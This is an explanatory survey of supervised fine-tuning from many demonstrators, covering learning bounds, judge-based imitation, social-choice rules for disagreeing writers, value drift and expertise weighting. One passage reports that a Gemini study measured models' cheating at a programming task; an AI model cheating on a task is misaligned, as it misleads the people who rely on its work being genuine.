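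When many people supply the demonstrations, the policy class must contain their pooled policy, which depends on each person's habits and their share of the data on every topic.

Suppose a million policies are enough to describe any one writer. Forty writers with unrelated habits then have $10^{240}$ possible combinations of policies, and the logarithm in the bound becomes about 32 times as large. The number of demonstrations needed for a one-point gap rises from 10,500 to about 334,000, even if the shares are known. InstructGPT's contractors, who also numbered about 40, covered some 13,000 prompts. Shared instructions would have made their habits overlap and reduced the number of combinations, but nobody knows by how much.

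If the class leaves the pooled policy out, the bound gains an extra term that more demonstrations don't remove.

Joshi and colleagues propose dropping the assumption about the demonstrators. They point out that modeling how particular students write their solutions is different from modeling what makes a solution correct. They assume only that the true rule for correctness belongs to a known set, the reward class $\mathcal R$, and they let the demonstrators answer as they like.

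When every demonstration is correct, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class. Any policy class can be turned into a reward class that is no larger by replacing each policy with the rule that accepts exactly the answers that policy might give. The reverse fails because a single rule can allow a huge number of policies. For example, if ten questions have two correct answers each, and a demonstrator might favour either answer or use both equally on each question, one rule allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies.

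### Flawless demonstrations, bad copy

Maximum likelihood loses its guarantee under the weaker assumption. Joshi and colleagues prove this with two rules and two possible answers. Suppose the answers are British and American spelling, and a company accepts only British. The learner knows that the company accepts either British spelling alone or both spellings, but doesn't know which. All the demonstrations are correct, so they all use British spelling.

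A policy could write British English on every prompt in the training data and American English on every other prompt. This policy gives the demonstrations a probability of 1, the highest possible, and the lenient rule allows it, so maximum likelihood may select it. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely prompts, the policy would be right at most 1% of the time.

A policy that always writes British English also gives the demonstrations a probability of 1, and the theorem concerns the worst of the policies that tie in this way. A neural network would almost certainly learn the sensible policy, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. The example shows that likelihood alone doesn't exclude the absurd policy, but it gives no reason to expect SFT to choose it.

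A second counterexample has no ties. Each rule has only one policy, which picks evenly among all the answers the rule accepts. For the only question, rule A accepts 100 answers and rule B accepts 101, with one answer in common. Rule B is the true rule, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. After $n$ demonstrations the likelihood is $(1/100)^n$ under A and $(1/101)^n$ under B, so maximum likelihood picks A however much data there is, and the copy is right 1% of the time.

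This failure depends on forcing the copy to spread its answers evenly. A language model could put all its probability on the answer it kept seeing, and that answer would be correct. So one counterexample needs a learner with no preference for simple patterns, and the other needs a learner too rigid to copy a habit, but neither description fits SFT well.

### A learner that hedges between rules

The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose chooses its answers by weighting rules, without trying to match any demonstrator. It gives every rule in the class a weight of 1 and goes through the demonstrations one at a time. Before it sees each demonstration, it gives the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight. Once it sees the demonstration, it sets the weight to zero for rules that reject the demonstrated answer, doubles it for rules that accept the demonstrated answer but reject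 the learner's own, and leaves it unchanged for rules that accept both.

The table shows one round with four rules and possible answers A, B and C. Answer A has the most support, with a weight of 3, so the learner gives it. The demonstrator answers B.

| Rule | Answers it accepts | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A, C | 1 | 0 |

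Nobody tells the learner whether A was correct. A was correct if rule 2 is the true rule, but a mistake if rule 3 is, in which case rule 3 counts double in the next round.

The total weight never rises. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the rules that accept only the learner's answer, which lose everything, weigh at least as much as those that accept only the demonstrated answer, which double. Meanwhile the true rule doubles at every mistake, so after $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$. That can't exceed the starting total:

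$$2^M\le|\mathcal R|,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M\le\log_2|\mathcal R|.$$

With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it answers. Without the doubling, a majority vote among the rules that still fit the data can make nearly half a million mistakes.

To answer new questions, the trained learner picks a random point in its training and uses the weights it had then. With a million rules and $\delta=0.05$, about 26,500 flawless demonstrations guarantee that it is wrong at most 1% of the time. This bound doesn't depend on the number of demonstrators or the number of correct answers, so the same number of demonstrations is enough for forty writers with different styles as for one, as long as they all satisfy the same rule.

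### When the demonstrators make mistakes

For imperfect demonstrators, Joshi and colleagues soften the updates, so that a rule loses only part of its weight when a demonstration violates it. The guarantee is then relative to the demonstrators' accuracy, so if the pool is right 90% of the time, the learner should be right nearly 90% of the time. For a target gap of $\varepsilon$, the number of demonstrations needed also rises from order $1/\varepsilon$ to order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same slowdown as for maximum likelihood.

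Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that a learner can't avoid this in general if it returns one answer, but can if it returns two. In their simplest case, one question has two answers, one of them correct, and demonstrators give the correct one with probability $1/2+2\varepsilon$. A learner that picks at random is right half the time, which is $2\varepsilon$ below the demonstrators' accuracy. To come within $\varepsilon$ of that accuracy, it has to find out which answer is more common.

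With $\varepsilon=0.01$, replies split 52 to 48 on average in favor of the correct answer. In a sample of 100 replies, the number of correct ones typically differs from 52 by about 5, so the most common answer is correct only about two times in three. Raising that to 95% takes about 1,700 replies. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, it takes about 170,000, because the number needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

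A learner that returns both answers is right every time and doesn't need to count how often the demonstrators give each one. In larger problems it still has to discover which answers are possible, but this takes only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, or 100 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A type of question that makes up 1% of the data has a 63% chance of appearing at least once among 100 demonstrations and a 95% chance among 300.

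For a learner that returns $k$ answers, where $k$ is at least 2, Chakraborty and Ma prove that

$$n=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{3\ln|\mathcal R|}{\ln k}+3\ln\frac1\delta+1\right)$$

demonstrations are enough, however bad the demonstrators are. With a million rules, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 7,000 demonstrations for two answers and 2,800 for ten.

This measure scores the learner on the best of its several answers but the demonstrator on a single attempt. That's fair if a user picks from several drafts or a program can test each one. But on a yes-or-no question, a learner that returns both answers gets a perfect score without helping the user. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much accuracy would be lost if an imperfect checker chose among the answers.

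### Rules too many to count, or none that fits

All these bounds depend on the number of candidates. Joshi and colleagues suggest thinking of a reward class as all the settings of a neural network's parameters. A network with a billion 32-bit parameters has up to $2^{32\text{ billion}}$ settings, so the mistake bound is 32 billion, more than 10,000 times the number of examples in either of Olmo 3's fine-tuning sets. The maximum likelihood bound has the same problem for a policy of that size. The theorems are useful for comparing assumptions, but they don't explain why SFT works with a few thousand demonstrations.

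*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) extends the mistake bound to infinite classes by replacing the number of rules with a measure of how long an adversary could keep the learner making mistakes. Some infinite classes cannot be learned from demonstrations, even though they are easy to learn from other feedback. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every question has three possible answers. Under every rule but one, answer 1 is always correct, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the question. Under the remaining rule, the correct answers are always 2 and 3.

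If a learner could ask once whether answer 1 is correct, it would know how to answer every later question. But if the demonstrators never happen to give answer 1, the learner can't tell which kind of rule is true. Answering 1 might be wrong every time, and choosing between 2 and 3 might be wrong on half of all new questions. More demonstrations don't help, even though they are all correct.

Even for classes that can be learned from demonstrations, Hanneke and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the largest number of correct answers that any question has. Halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations if questions have up to two correct answers, and about a thousand times as many if they have up to ten. If each training example listed all its correct answers, halving the error would take only about twice as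 many examples. These are worst cases, and some classes are much easier to learn.

The other premise is that one rule in the list fits the data. The correct answers to a question may instead vary with something the record leaves out, such as whether the brother gambles. Suppose that two of three answers are acceptable on two thirds of occasions, and only the third is acceptable on the rest. Demonstrators always give an acceptable answer and choose evenly when there are two. Each answer then makes up a third of the data, so the learner can't tell which one is acceptable less often. If it picks that answer, it will be wrong two thirds of the time, whereas either of the others would be wrong one third of the time. Hanneke and colleagues adapt an argument by Pour and colleagues, using this kind of ambiguity to show that a learner can fall short of the best result by a fixed amount however much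 data it has.

Pour and colleagues also criticise how Joshi and colleagues measure success when no rule fits. The measure scores the learner by whichever rule accepts the most demonstrations, which can be a rule that accepts nearly everything, including bad answers.

### Relatives tried on language models

Joshi and colleagues didn't test their learner on a language model. A direct implementation would have to store a weight for every rule, which is impossible for a class of neural networks. They leave a practical version for SFT as an open problem. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) reuses their bound, but in a purely theoretical setting.

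The practical methods closest to the hedging learner train two models against each other. A judge learns to distinguish the demonstrators' answers from the generator's, and the generator learns by reinforcement to produce answers that the judge classifies as demonstrations. The hedging learner has a similar alternation, in which it keeps raising the weight of rules that the demonstrator satisfies and the learner doesn't.

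In *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), the judge compares a demonstrated answer with a generated one and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, the method was 13.7 percentage points more accurate than baselines, including SFT, that also had no answer checker. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the gain was 8.2 points.

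*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) used a separate judge that sees only the question and the final answer. The method matched reinforcement learning with a real answer checker on multiplying four-digit numbers, writing arithmetic expressions in code and working out chemical formulas, when the judge was capable enough and training was long enough. On the code task, SFT reached about 45%. With the largest judge (32 billion parameters), the method ended up ahead of the versions that used the checker.

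These gains don't show that a small reward class is the better assumption. The generators learned to reason before answering and trained on their own attempts, and either could explain much of the advantage over SFT. The demonstrations also had none of the conflicts found among mixed demonstrators, at least on the tasks with exact answers.

In a mixed pool, the method might well reproduce the mistakes. Cai and colleagues derive their version as an approximation to maximum likelihood. If a judge can notice any difference, the generator can escape detection only by matching the whole pool, including how often the tenth writer's false claim appears. The hedging learner avoids this because its rules concern only correctness. A judge may also reward the wrong features. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that simply labelling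 expert text as good and generated text as bad teaches the judge to recognise style. Bou and colleagues reply that style stops being a useful clue once the generator has copied it, which pushes a capable judge towards deeper differences.

### When the proportions are the goal

Joshi and colleagues consider matching the demonstrators a more general problem than answering correctly, and they quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to "solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Even on questions without a consensus, they would have a model explain its uncertainty in one fuller answer instead of sampling from a population's answers.

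That advice doesn't suit every use. A chess program meant as a practice partner for beginners should make beginners' mistakes about as often as they do. A simulation of how a population would answer a survey needs the minority answers as well as the most popular one. A writing tool shouldn't give every user the same story, even a very good one.

Bou and colleagues created such a case by asking a model for a believable research abstract without naming a field, and using only biomedical abstracts as references. No single abstract is the correct reply, so the model had to learn the range of subjects from the judge's feedback. Its abstracts shifted towards biomedical topics and stayed varied. In a second experiment, the model wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grants from their titles, and scientists found these harder to tell from real ones than abstracts by leading general-purpose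 models. The test measured how closely the abstracts resembled real ones, so judging the proposals' value, such as whether reviewers would have funded them, would need a different test.

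## When demonstrators disagree about values

Anyone with the right knowledge can check a chess move or a claim about the courts, and so can tell whether a model improves when it drops a less common answer. There may be no such check on whether to lend a brother money, because the five writers who would lend and the four who would refuse may disagree about values rather than facts. A model that answers has to settle their disagreement, and each outcome of imitation amounts to a different rule for doing so.

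### Imitation as a rule of collective choice

| Outcome of imitation | The rule it amounts to | Advice about the brother |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Draw a writer at random for each answer | Yes to 50% of users, no to 40%, the false claim to 10% |
| Greedy decoding of whole replies | Give everyone the most popular answer | Yes, with written terms |
| Averaging | Give everyone a midpoint | Half the sum on a handshake |
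| Inferring the demonstrator | Follow the writers who resemble the user | Depends on how the user writes |
| Mode collapse caused by a chance of training | Draw one writer for everybody | Nearly always the same, but another training run might have favoured a different answer |

Social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine conflicting preferences, calls the first rule a random dictatorship. Each view gets the same share of answers as it has of the pool. Writers have no reason to misstate their views, because a writer who opposes lending can only make "no" rarer by writing something else. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options and no limits on what people may prefer, a random dictatorship is the only rule that treats everyone equally, never rewards dishonesty and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another. But people can still gain influence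 by writing more, since a volunteer who contributes twice as many replies has twice the chance of being the dictator.

A single model with random outputs can replace a separate lottery program. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model can give everyone the same expected benefit as a random dictatorship, exactly or to any desired accuracy. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the responses.

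Mixing is harder to defend to the users. Two people who ask the same question can get opposite advice by chance, and neither knows that the answer was picked at random. Someone who wants to hear "no" has a 78% chance of getting it at least once in three tries. A view held by one writer in a hundred, however cruel, will appear in one answer in a hundred.

The lottery also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose a chatbot's jokes about an illness would mildly please nine people, for a gain of 1 each, but hurt a tenth who has the illness, for a loss of 50. A random dictator would allow the jokes 90% of the time, for an average total of −36.9, while a ban would give zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how far a random dictatorship can fall short of the best total in such cases. The loss was modest in their four sets of real preferences, which covered kidney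 allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The problem is hard to detect from demonstrations because a reply doesn't show how much its writer cares.

Greedy decoding treats users alike. Its answer pleases more of the writers than any other single answer would. It also drops rare extreme views along with rare mistakes, and is easier to test before release. But if five writers favour lending and four oppose it, the answer leaves out the view of the four, and if the same people are outvoted on every question, their views never appear. The most popular answer may also lack majority support. If the five who favour lending split into three who want written terms and two who would make the money a gift, the model answers "no", which only four of the nine writers chose.

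A compromise can be the best result when each side mainly wants to avoid the other's preferred outcome. It can also fail to give either side what it cared about. Suppose five writers insist on written terms for a loan and the other four oppose the loan. Lending half the sum on a handshake gives the five a loan without written terms, and gives the four a loan they didn't want.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If nine writers would lend $200 and the tenth would lend $300, the average of their honest answers is $210. But the tenth writer can move the average to $300, the amount they actually favor, by writing $1,200. SFT has no built-in tendency to average text like this, so a developer who wanted compromises would have to ask demonstrators for them.

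Developers can also choose the rule openly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) proposes simulating a vote among people over possible responses and then fine-tuning the model on the winner. The vote could instead pick three winners, and the developer would combine them into one reply that lists them as typical answers. The user would then see that people disagree, although someone still has to decide how many views to include.

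Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model trained on pooled comparisons, and sampled accordingly, benefits or harms people as if it picked a random annotator for each question. Training that instead pushes the model towards the highest reward can produce a different result. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites a proof that standard preference training ranks responses by the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

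The Borda winner can lose to another option by majority vote. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer a loan on written terms to a smaller loan, and the smaller loan to no loan. The other four like the smaller loan best and the loan on written terms least. The smaller loan wins the Borda count 14 to 12, although six of the ten prefer the loan on written terms.

A developer can also aim to guarantee everyone a minimum benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the best policy that does this and tested it on preferences estimated for 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Pooled preference training, a random dictatorship and even the policy with the highest total benefit each left some of these people worse off than if a coin toss had chosen the responses. Setting a minimum prevented this but lowered the average benefit. It also requires the developer to know each person's preferences,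 which anonymous demonstrations don't reveal.

### Where a model's stances come from

A model's opinions could come from its general training, its demonstrations or the later comparisons. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through the last two of these stages. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion), each on one of two popular datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from real users' conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca supplied about 47,000 examples of instructions and replies generated by an OpenAI model.

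At regular intervals during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They adapted the questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

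Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. When Llama 3B trained on WildChat, the neutral share of its answers about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. On Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 0.01, while the supportive share rose by 0.15. The models' new stances resembled those in the datasets, although neither dataset was meant to teach political views. Of the WildChat examples on related subjects, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

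Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference optimisation methods to the fine-tuned models. PPO trains a separate reward model and uses reinforcement learning, while DPO and SimPO learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They conclude that, with two widely used preference datasets, these methods changed the models' values little or not at all.

"Little or no change" is somewhat too strong for one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The paper gives figures for three topics, and the neutral share fell by 0.05 to 0.24 in all nine combinations of topic and method. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca did, though from a different starting point. It raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

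The preference data may explain why the changes weren't larger. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. To test this, the researchers had another model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive responses as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3B's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When they marked the opposing responses as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO's penalty for departing from the SFT model kept the model's stance from shifting, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

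A result from much larger models supports this. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers applied only SFT to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They found that the resulting models were remarkably similar to the released ones on ethical dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and cheating at a programming task. They warn against assuming the same of other model families. However, removing unwanted demonstrations may not remove the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) reports that filtering SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

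WildChat also contains conflicting kinds of reply within one demonstration set. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of its neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. By this estimate, about 45% of the replies on disputed topics were refusals, 27% gave several sides and 28% took one. All of them came from a chatbot, so the conflict wasn't between people. The study also counted both refusals and balanced answers as neutral, so it doesn't show whether the trained models refused as often as the chatbot had in their training data. A cleaner test would train several copies of a model on the same questions, with a different proportion of refusals for each copy, and count how often each one refused.

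### Whose ratings, and how to combine them

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how a model changes depending on who judges its training material. They used ratings rather than demonstrations. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. The prompts all concerned gender. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), the researchers had asked a model without safety training to respond from several perspectives, including those of a Republican voter and a believer in patriarchy.

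People who rated the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These group differences come from a statistical model of ordered ratings and probably describe odds, not points on the five-point scale. Members of the same group also disagreed about toxicity, with agreement scores between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

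The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models separately on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between White and Black participants' ratings was also about 5 points. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's.

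These scores don't show that one group's ratings are better. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so what counted as an improvement depended on how it judged emotional awareness. Human experts agreed with 85% of its judgements, but judging from the participants' own ratings, different experts might have set a different standard.

Another experiment compared five ways of handling raters who disagreed about toxicity. The table shows how much each reduced a model's toxicity compared with no fine-tuning.

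| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Reduction in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Use the average | 22.9 |
| Use the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Use only the first person's rating | 14.6 |
| Use only responses on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference. Each response had about three ratings, so keeping them all gave the model more examples, while requiring full agreement would have removed most responses. But averaging left only one rating per response and did almost as well as keeping them all, probably because an average still reflects a minority's strong objection, which a majority vote ignores.

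The result may not carry over to demonstrations. Toxicity ratings lie on a scale, so a response that one person finds very toxic and two find harmless can sensibly get a score in between, but there is no midpoint between "yes" and "no". The five methods in the experiment could also be ranked by how well they met a fixed goal, lower toxicity, whereas the writers in the loan example disagree about the goal.

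### Models with a narrower range of views than people

Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, criticises the usual assumption that people's preferences are all alike. In Sorensen's framework, a model can respect differences in values by giving several reasonable answers at once, adopting a particular perspective on request, or matching the spread of answers in a population. Sorensen finds that ordinary instruction training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, makes models worse at adapting to particular people's judgements and at matching a population. It also causes mode collapse, in which the model keeps giving the same few answers to questions that have many valid ones.

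In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) measured the third ability by comparing models' probabilities with people's answers. The table shows the results for GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions asked around the world. A divergence of 0 would mean a perfect match. The last column shows the effect of applying their training method to the base model.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training | After Spectrum Tuning |
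|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Instruction training also made models worse at adapting to one person. The researchers showed Gemma several of a respondent's answers to the World Values Survey and asked it to predict the next. Instruction training lowered accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but it raised cross-entropy from 1.50 to 4.10. When the instruction-trained model's top guess was wrong, it gave far too little probability to the respondent's actual answer.

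*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows this effect in simulated opinion polls. GPT-4o played survey respondents with specified ages, incomes, party loyalties and other traits. The researchers repeated some combinations of respondent and question 50 times each, and for 57% of these the model gave the same answer every time. When they asked it to estimate how the whole population would answer, its error was less than half as large as when it played individual respondents (0.22 compared with 0.46 in total variation distance).

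Rewording the questions and changing the order of the answer options brought the simulated poll 21% closer to the real one. Each version of a question tended to produce its own fixed answer, so varying the versions restored some of the spread of answers. An ordinary user doesn't vary the question, so the view they hear may depend on their wording rather than on a random draw. The experiment didn't measure how often rewording alone reversed an answer, because the order of the options changed too.

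The same paper measured the problem at four stages of training OLMo 2, an open model. The model had to choose among options with stated probabilities. The distance between its choices and those probabilities was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after preference optimisation and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Preference optimisation therefore widened the gap about as much as SFT did. This is compatible with the finding that preference optimisation rarely changes a model's stance, since it can make a model repeat its most common answer more often without changing which answer that is.

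### Attempts to restore the range

Spectrum Tuning is a form of SFT. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks with many possible outputs, such as one person's survey answers, poems in a given form or random draws from a distribution. Each training sequence describes a task and then gives examples of its outputs in random order. Training makes one pass through the data and applies ordinary cross-entropy loss only to the outputs.

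The first output in a sequence trains the model to spread its probability over the many outputs that fit the description. Later outputs train it to adjust those probabilities based on the earlier ones. After several answers by a religious conservative, for example, it should assign more probability to answers that a religious conservative would give.

In 21 comparisons on datasets the models hadn't trained on, the method matched the target distribution better than the base model in 10 cases, equally well in 10 and worse in one. It also kept more than 90% of the probability on valid answers, compared with about half for the base models. The method did worse when the training tasks mostly had one right answer, with an average divergence of 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equally small set of the varied tasks. This fits the earlier evidence that training with cross-entropy reproduces the variety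 in the data when there is enough of it.

The resulting models are less useful as assistants. They do worse than instruction-trained models on general tests and often ignore requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best chat answer and covering the full range of answers may conflict so much that developers will need separate models.

Other methods start from models that already follow instructions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains a model to draw its answers from the distribution it gives when asked for one. The trained model's answers match that distribution more closely than those produced by the best prompting method. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which needs no further training, has a model write out the perspectives of different kinds of people and then uses them to estimate a population's opinions. Its estimates diverged from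 real survey results by 8% to 26% less than those of an earlier method, Modular Pluralism.

A model that matches a population's values does not necessarily give good advice. If 30% of a country holds a prejudice, a faithful simulation should express it 30% of the time, but few people would want that from an assistant. Someone also has to choose which population to match, and the proportions would differ between a national sample, the world's adults and a company's customers.

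### One written policy for every demonstrator

A developer can try to settle disagreements before training by giving all demonstrators the same written policy. For example, the policy might require replies to explain the main considerations and leave the decision to the user when reasonable people differ over a family matter. If all ten writers follow it, they will give much the same reply, and it will matter far less whether the model mixes their answers or picks the most common one.

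A written policy also makes the model's behaviour easier to question. A user who objects to an answer can point to the sentence that led to it and argue for a change. There is no such sentence to challenge when the answer comes from a five-to-four split among anonymous contractors, who may never have known that they disagreed. The instructions for InstructGPT's contractors and OpenAssistant's volunteers already served partly as such a policy, though mostly on quality, tone and safety.

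Ali and colleagues criticise Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a list of principles written in advance, for bypassing human disagreement and risking a narrow set of values. In the loan example, whoever wrote the policy has decided for the ten writers. A neutral policy also imposes a value judgement. The four writers who think family loans are a mistake may regard a balanced reply as bad advice, and many people would object to a balanced reply on a topic such as racism.

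The objection is right about who gets the power, but that power exists even without a policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that pooled preference training already gives some people more influence than others, depending on who is in the annotator pool. The same is true of demonstrations. A developer who hires mostly young contractors from two countries has made a choice about values, even if unintentionally. Writing the choice down at least lets other people see it. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open the governance question of who should make it.

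The people affected could help to write the policy. Their views would still have to be combined, but this would be easier if they negotiated over the whole policy instead of voting on each question, which gives nothing to a group that is always outvoted. In a negotiation, people can trade, so those who care most about family loans might get the rule they want on loans in return for conceding on how to discipline a pet.

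Demonstrators who accept the same policy can still interpret it differently. Two careful writers may agree that replies should be balanced when reasonable people differ, but disagree about whether reasonable people differ on hitting a dog. One will then list the acceptable methods and the other will refuse, and both replies will go into the training set as examples of the policy.

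## Weighting, selecting and labelling demonstrators

When one writer lists acceptable ways to discipline a dog and another refuses to, ordinary SFT trains the model to imitate both. A developer who knows more about the writers can instead give more weight to those who seem reliable, select or repair replies before training, or tell the model who wrote each reply. Weighting assumes there is one right way to respond and that departures from it are errors. Selection assumes the selector can recognise a good reply. Labelling needs only accurate labels, but it leaves the choice between writers until later.

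### Estimating expertise without a test

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* introduced ILEED, a method that requires a record of who gave each demonstration but not of how skilled they are. It assumes that every demonstrator follows the same best policy some of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. A demonstrator's expertise is the share of the time they follow the best policy, and it can vary with the situation. Training searches for the policy and expertise values that make the recorded actions most probable. If everyone's expertise is 1, the method is the same as ordinary behavioural cloning.

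Knowing who gave each demonstration can be enough to estimate expertise, because a model can learn to predict good actions from the situation but can't predict random ones. The best fit therefore assigns high expertise to people whose actions follow a common pattern. These people don't all have to face the same situations, because the policy carries over to similar ones.

The same data can still fit more than one policy. Suppose a writer says yes 75% of the time and no 25%. The writer may be perfectly following a best policy that has those shares. Or the best policy may be to always say yes, and the writer follows it half the time and tosses a coin otherwise, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The paper proves that the method can find the true policy if it is given the skills each situation requires and those requirements overlap in the right way. Otherwise it may treat real variety as error.

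In a simulated grid world with obstacles, one of ten demonstrators nearly always acted well and the other nine acted almost at random. ILEED scored 0.91 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.18 for behavioural cloning. When all ten were equally good, ILEED still scored higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.63. There were no weaker demonstrators to discount in that case, so part of its advantage must come from treating rare, odd actions as noise rather than from comparing demonstrators.

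Results on the nut-placing data from Mandlekar and colleagues also cast doubt on whether ILEED's gains come from weighting people by skill. ILEED raised success from 39% to 47% with data from only the two weakest operators, and from 66% to 73% with data from only the two best. With all six operators, whose skills differed most, it did no better than the ordinary recurrent policy, at 78%. The gain should have been largest there if weighting by skill were the cause.

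ILEED has a clearer advantage when demonstrators are good at different things. In another grid world, each of three demonstrators had mastered one task and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 on average, while ILEED scored 0.70 by learning each task mainly from the demonstrator who had mastered it.

### A version for language models

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, adapted this idea to language models that choose from a fixed set of $K$ answers. Each annotator $i$ has a single expertise value $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, which the model learns during training. The probability that this annotator gives answer $y$ to question $x$ is

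$$P(y\mid x,i)=\beta_i\,q(y\mid x)+\frac{1-\beta_i}{K},$$

where $q$ is the model's own probability for the answer. The second term is a uniform guess.

Suppose three annotators have expertise values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and a question has four options. The first annotator chooses A and the other two choose B. If A is right, these choices have a probability of 0.925 × 0.225² = 0.047. If B is right, they have a probability of 0.025 × 0.325² = 0.003. A is therefore about 18 times as likely as B, even though B has two of the three votes.

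During training, the formula multiplies the effect that a label would have in ordinary SFT by

$$\frac{\beta_i\,q}{\beta_i\,q+(1-\beta_i)/K}.$$

A label counts for less when the model gives it a lower probability, whichever annotator chose it. If the model gives each option a probability of 0.25, the factors are 0.9 for the first annotator and 0.1 for the others. If it gives the chosen label a probability of only 0.01, the factors fall to 0.26 and 0.004.

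Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on four sets of labels from real annotators, using Flan-T5, a family of small language models. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the 250-million-parameter version. Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates each annotator's typical errors and combines their labels before training. Both this method and majority voting need several labels per item.

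| Dataset | One label per item: SFT | One label per item: REALM | All labels: SFT | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid–Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxic comments | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

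The labels are real, but for each dataset the researchers built an artificial pool from only the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference answers. REALM would probably help less with an ordinary pool. It made almost no difference on the emotion labels, which came from trained people of similar quality.

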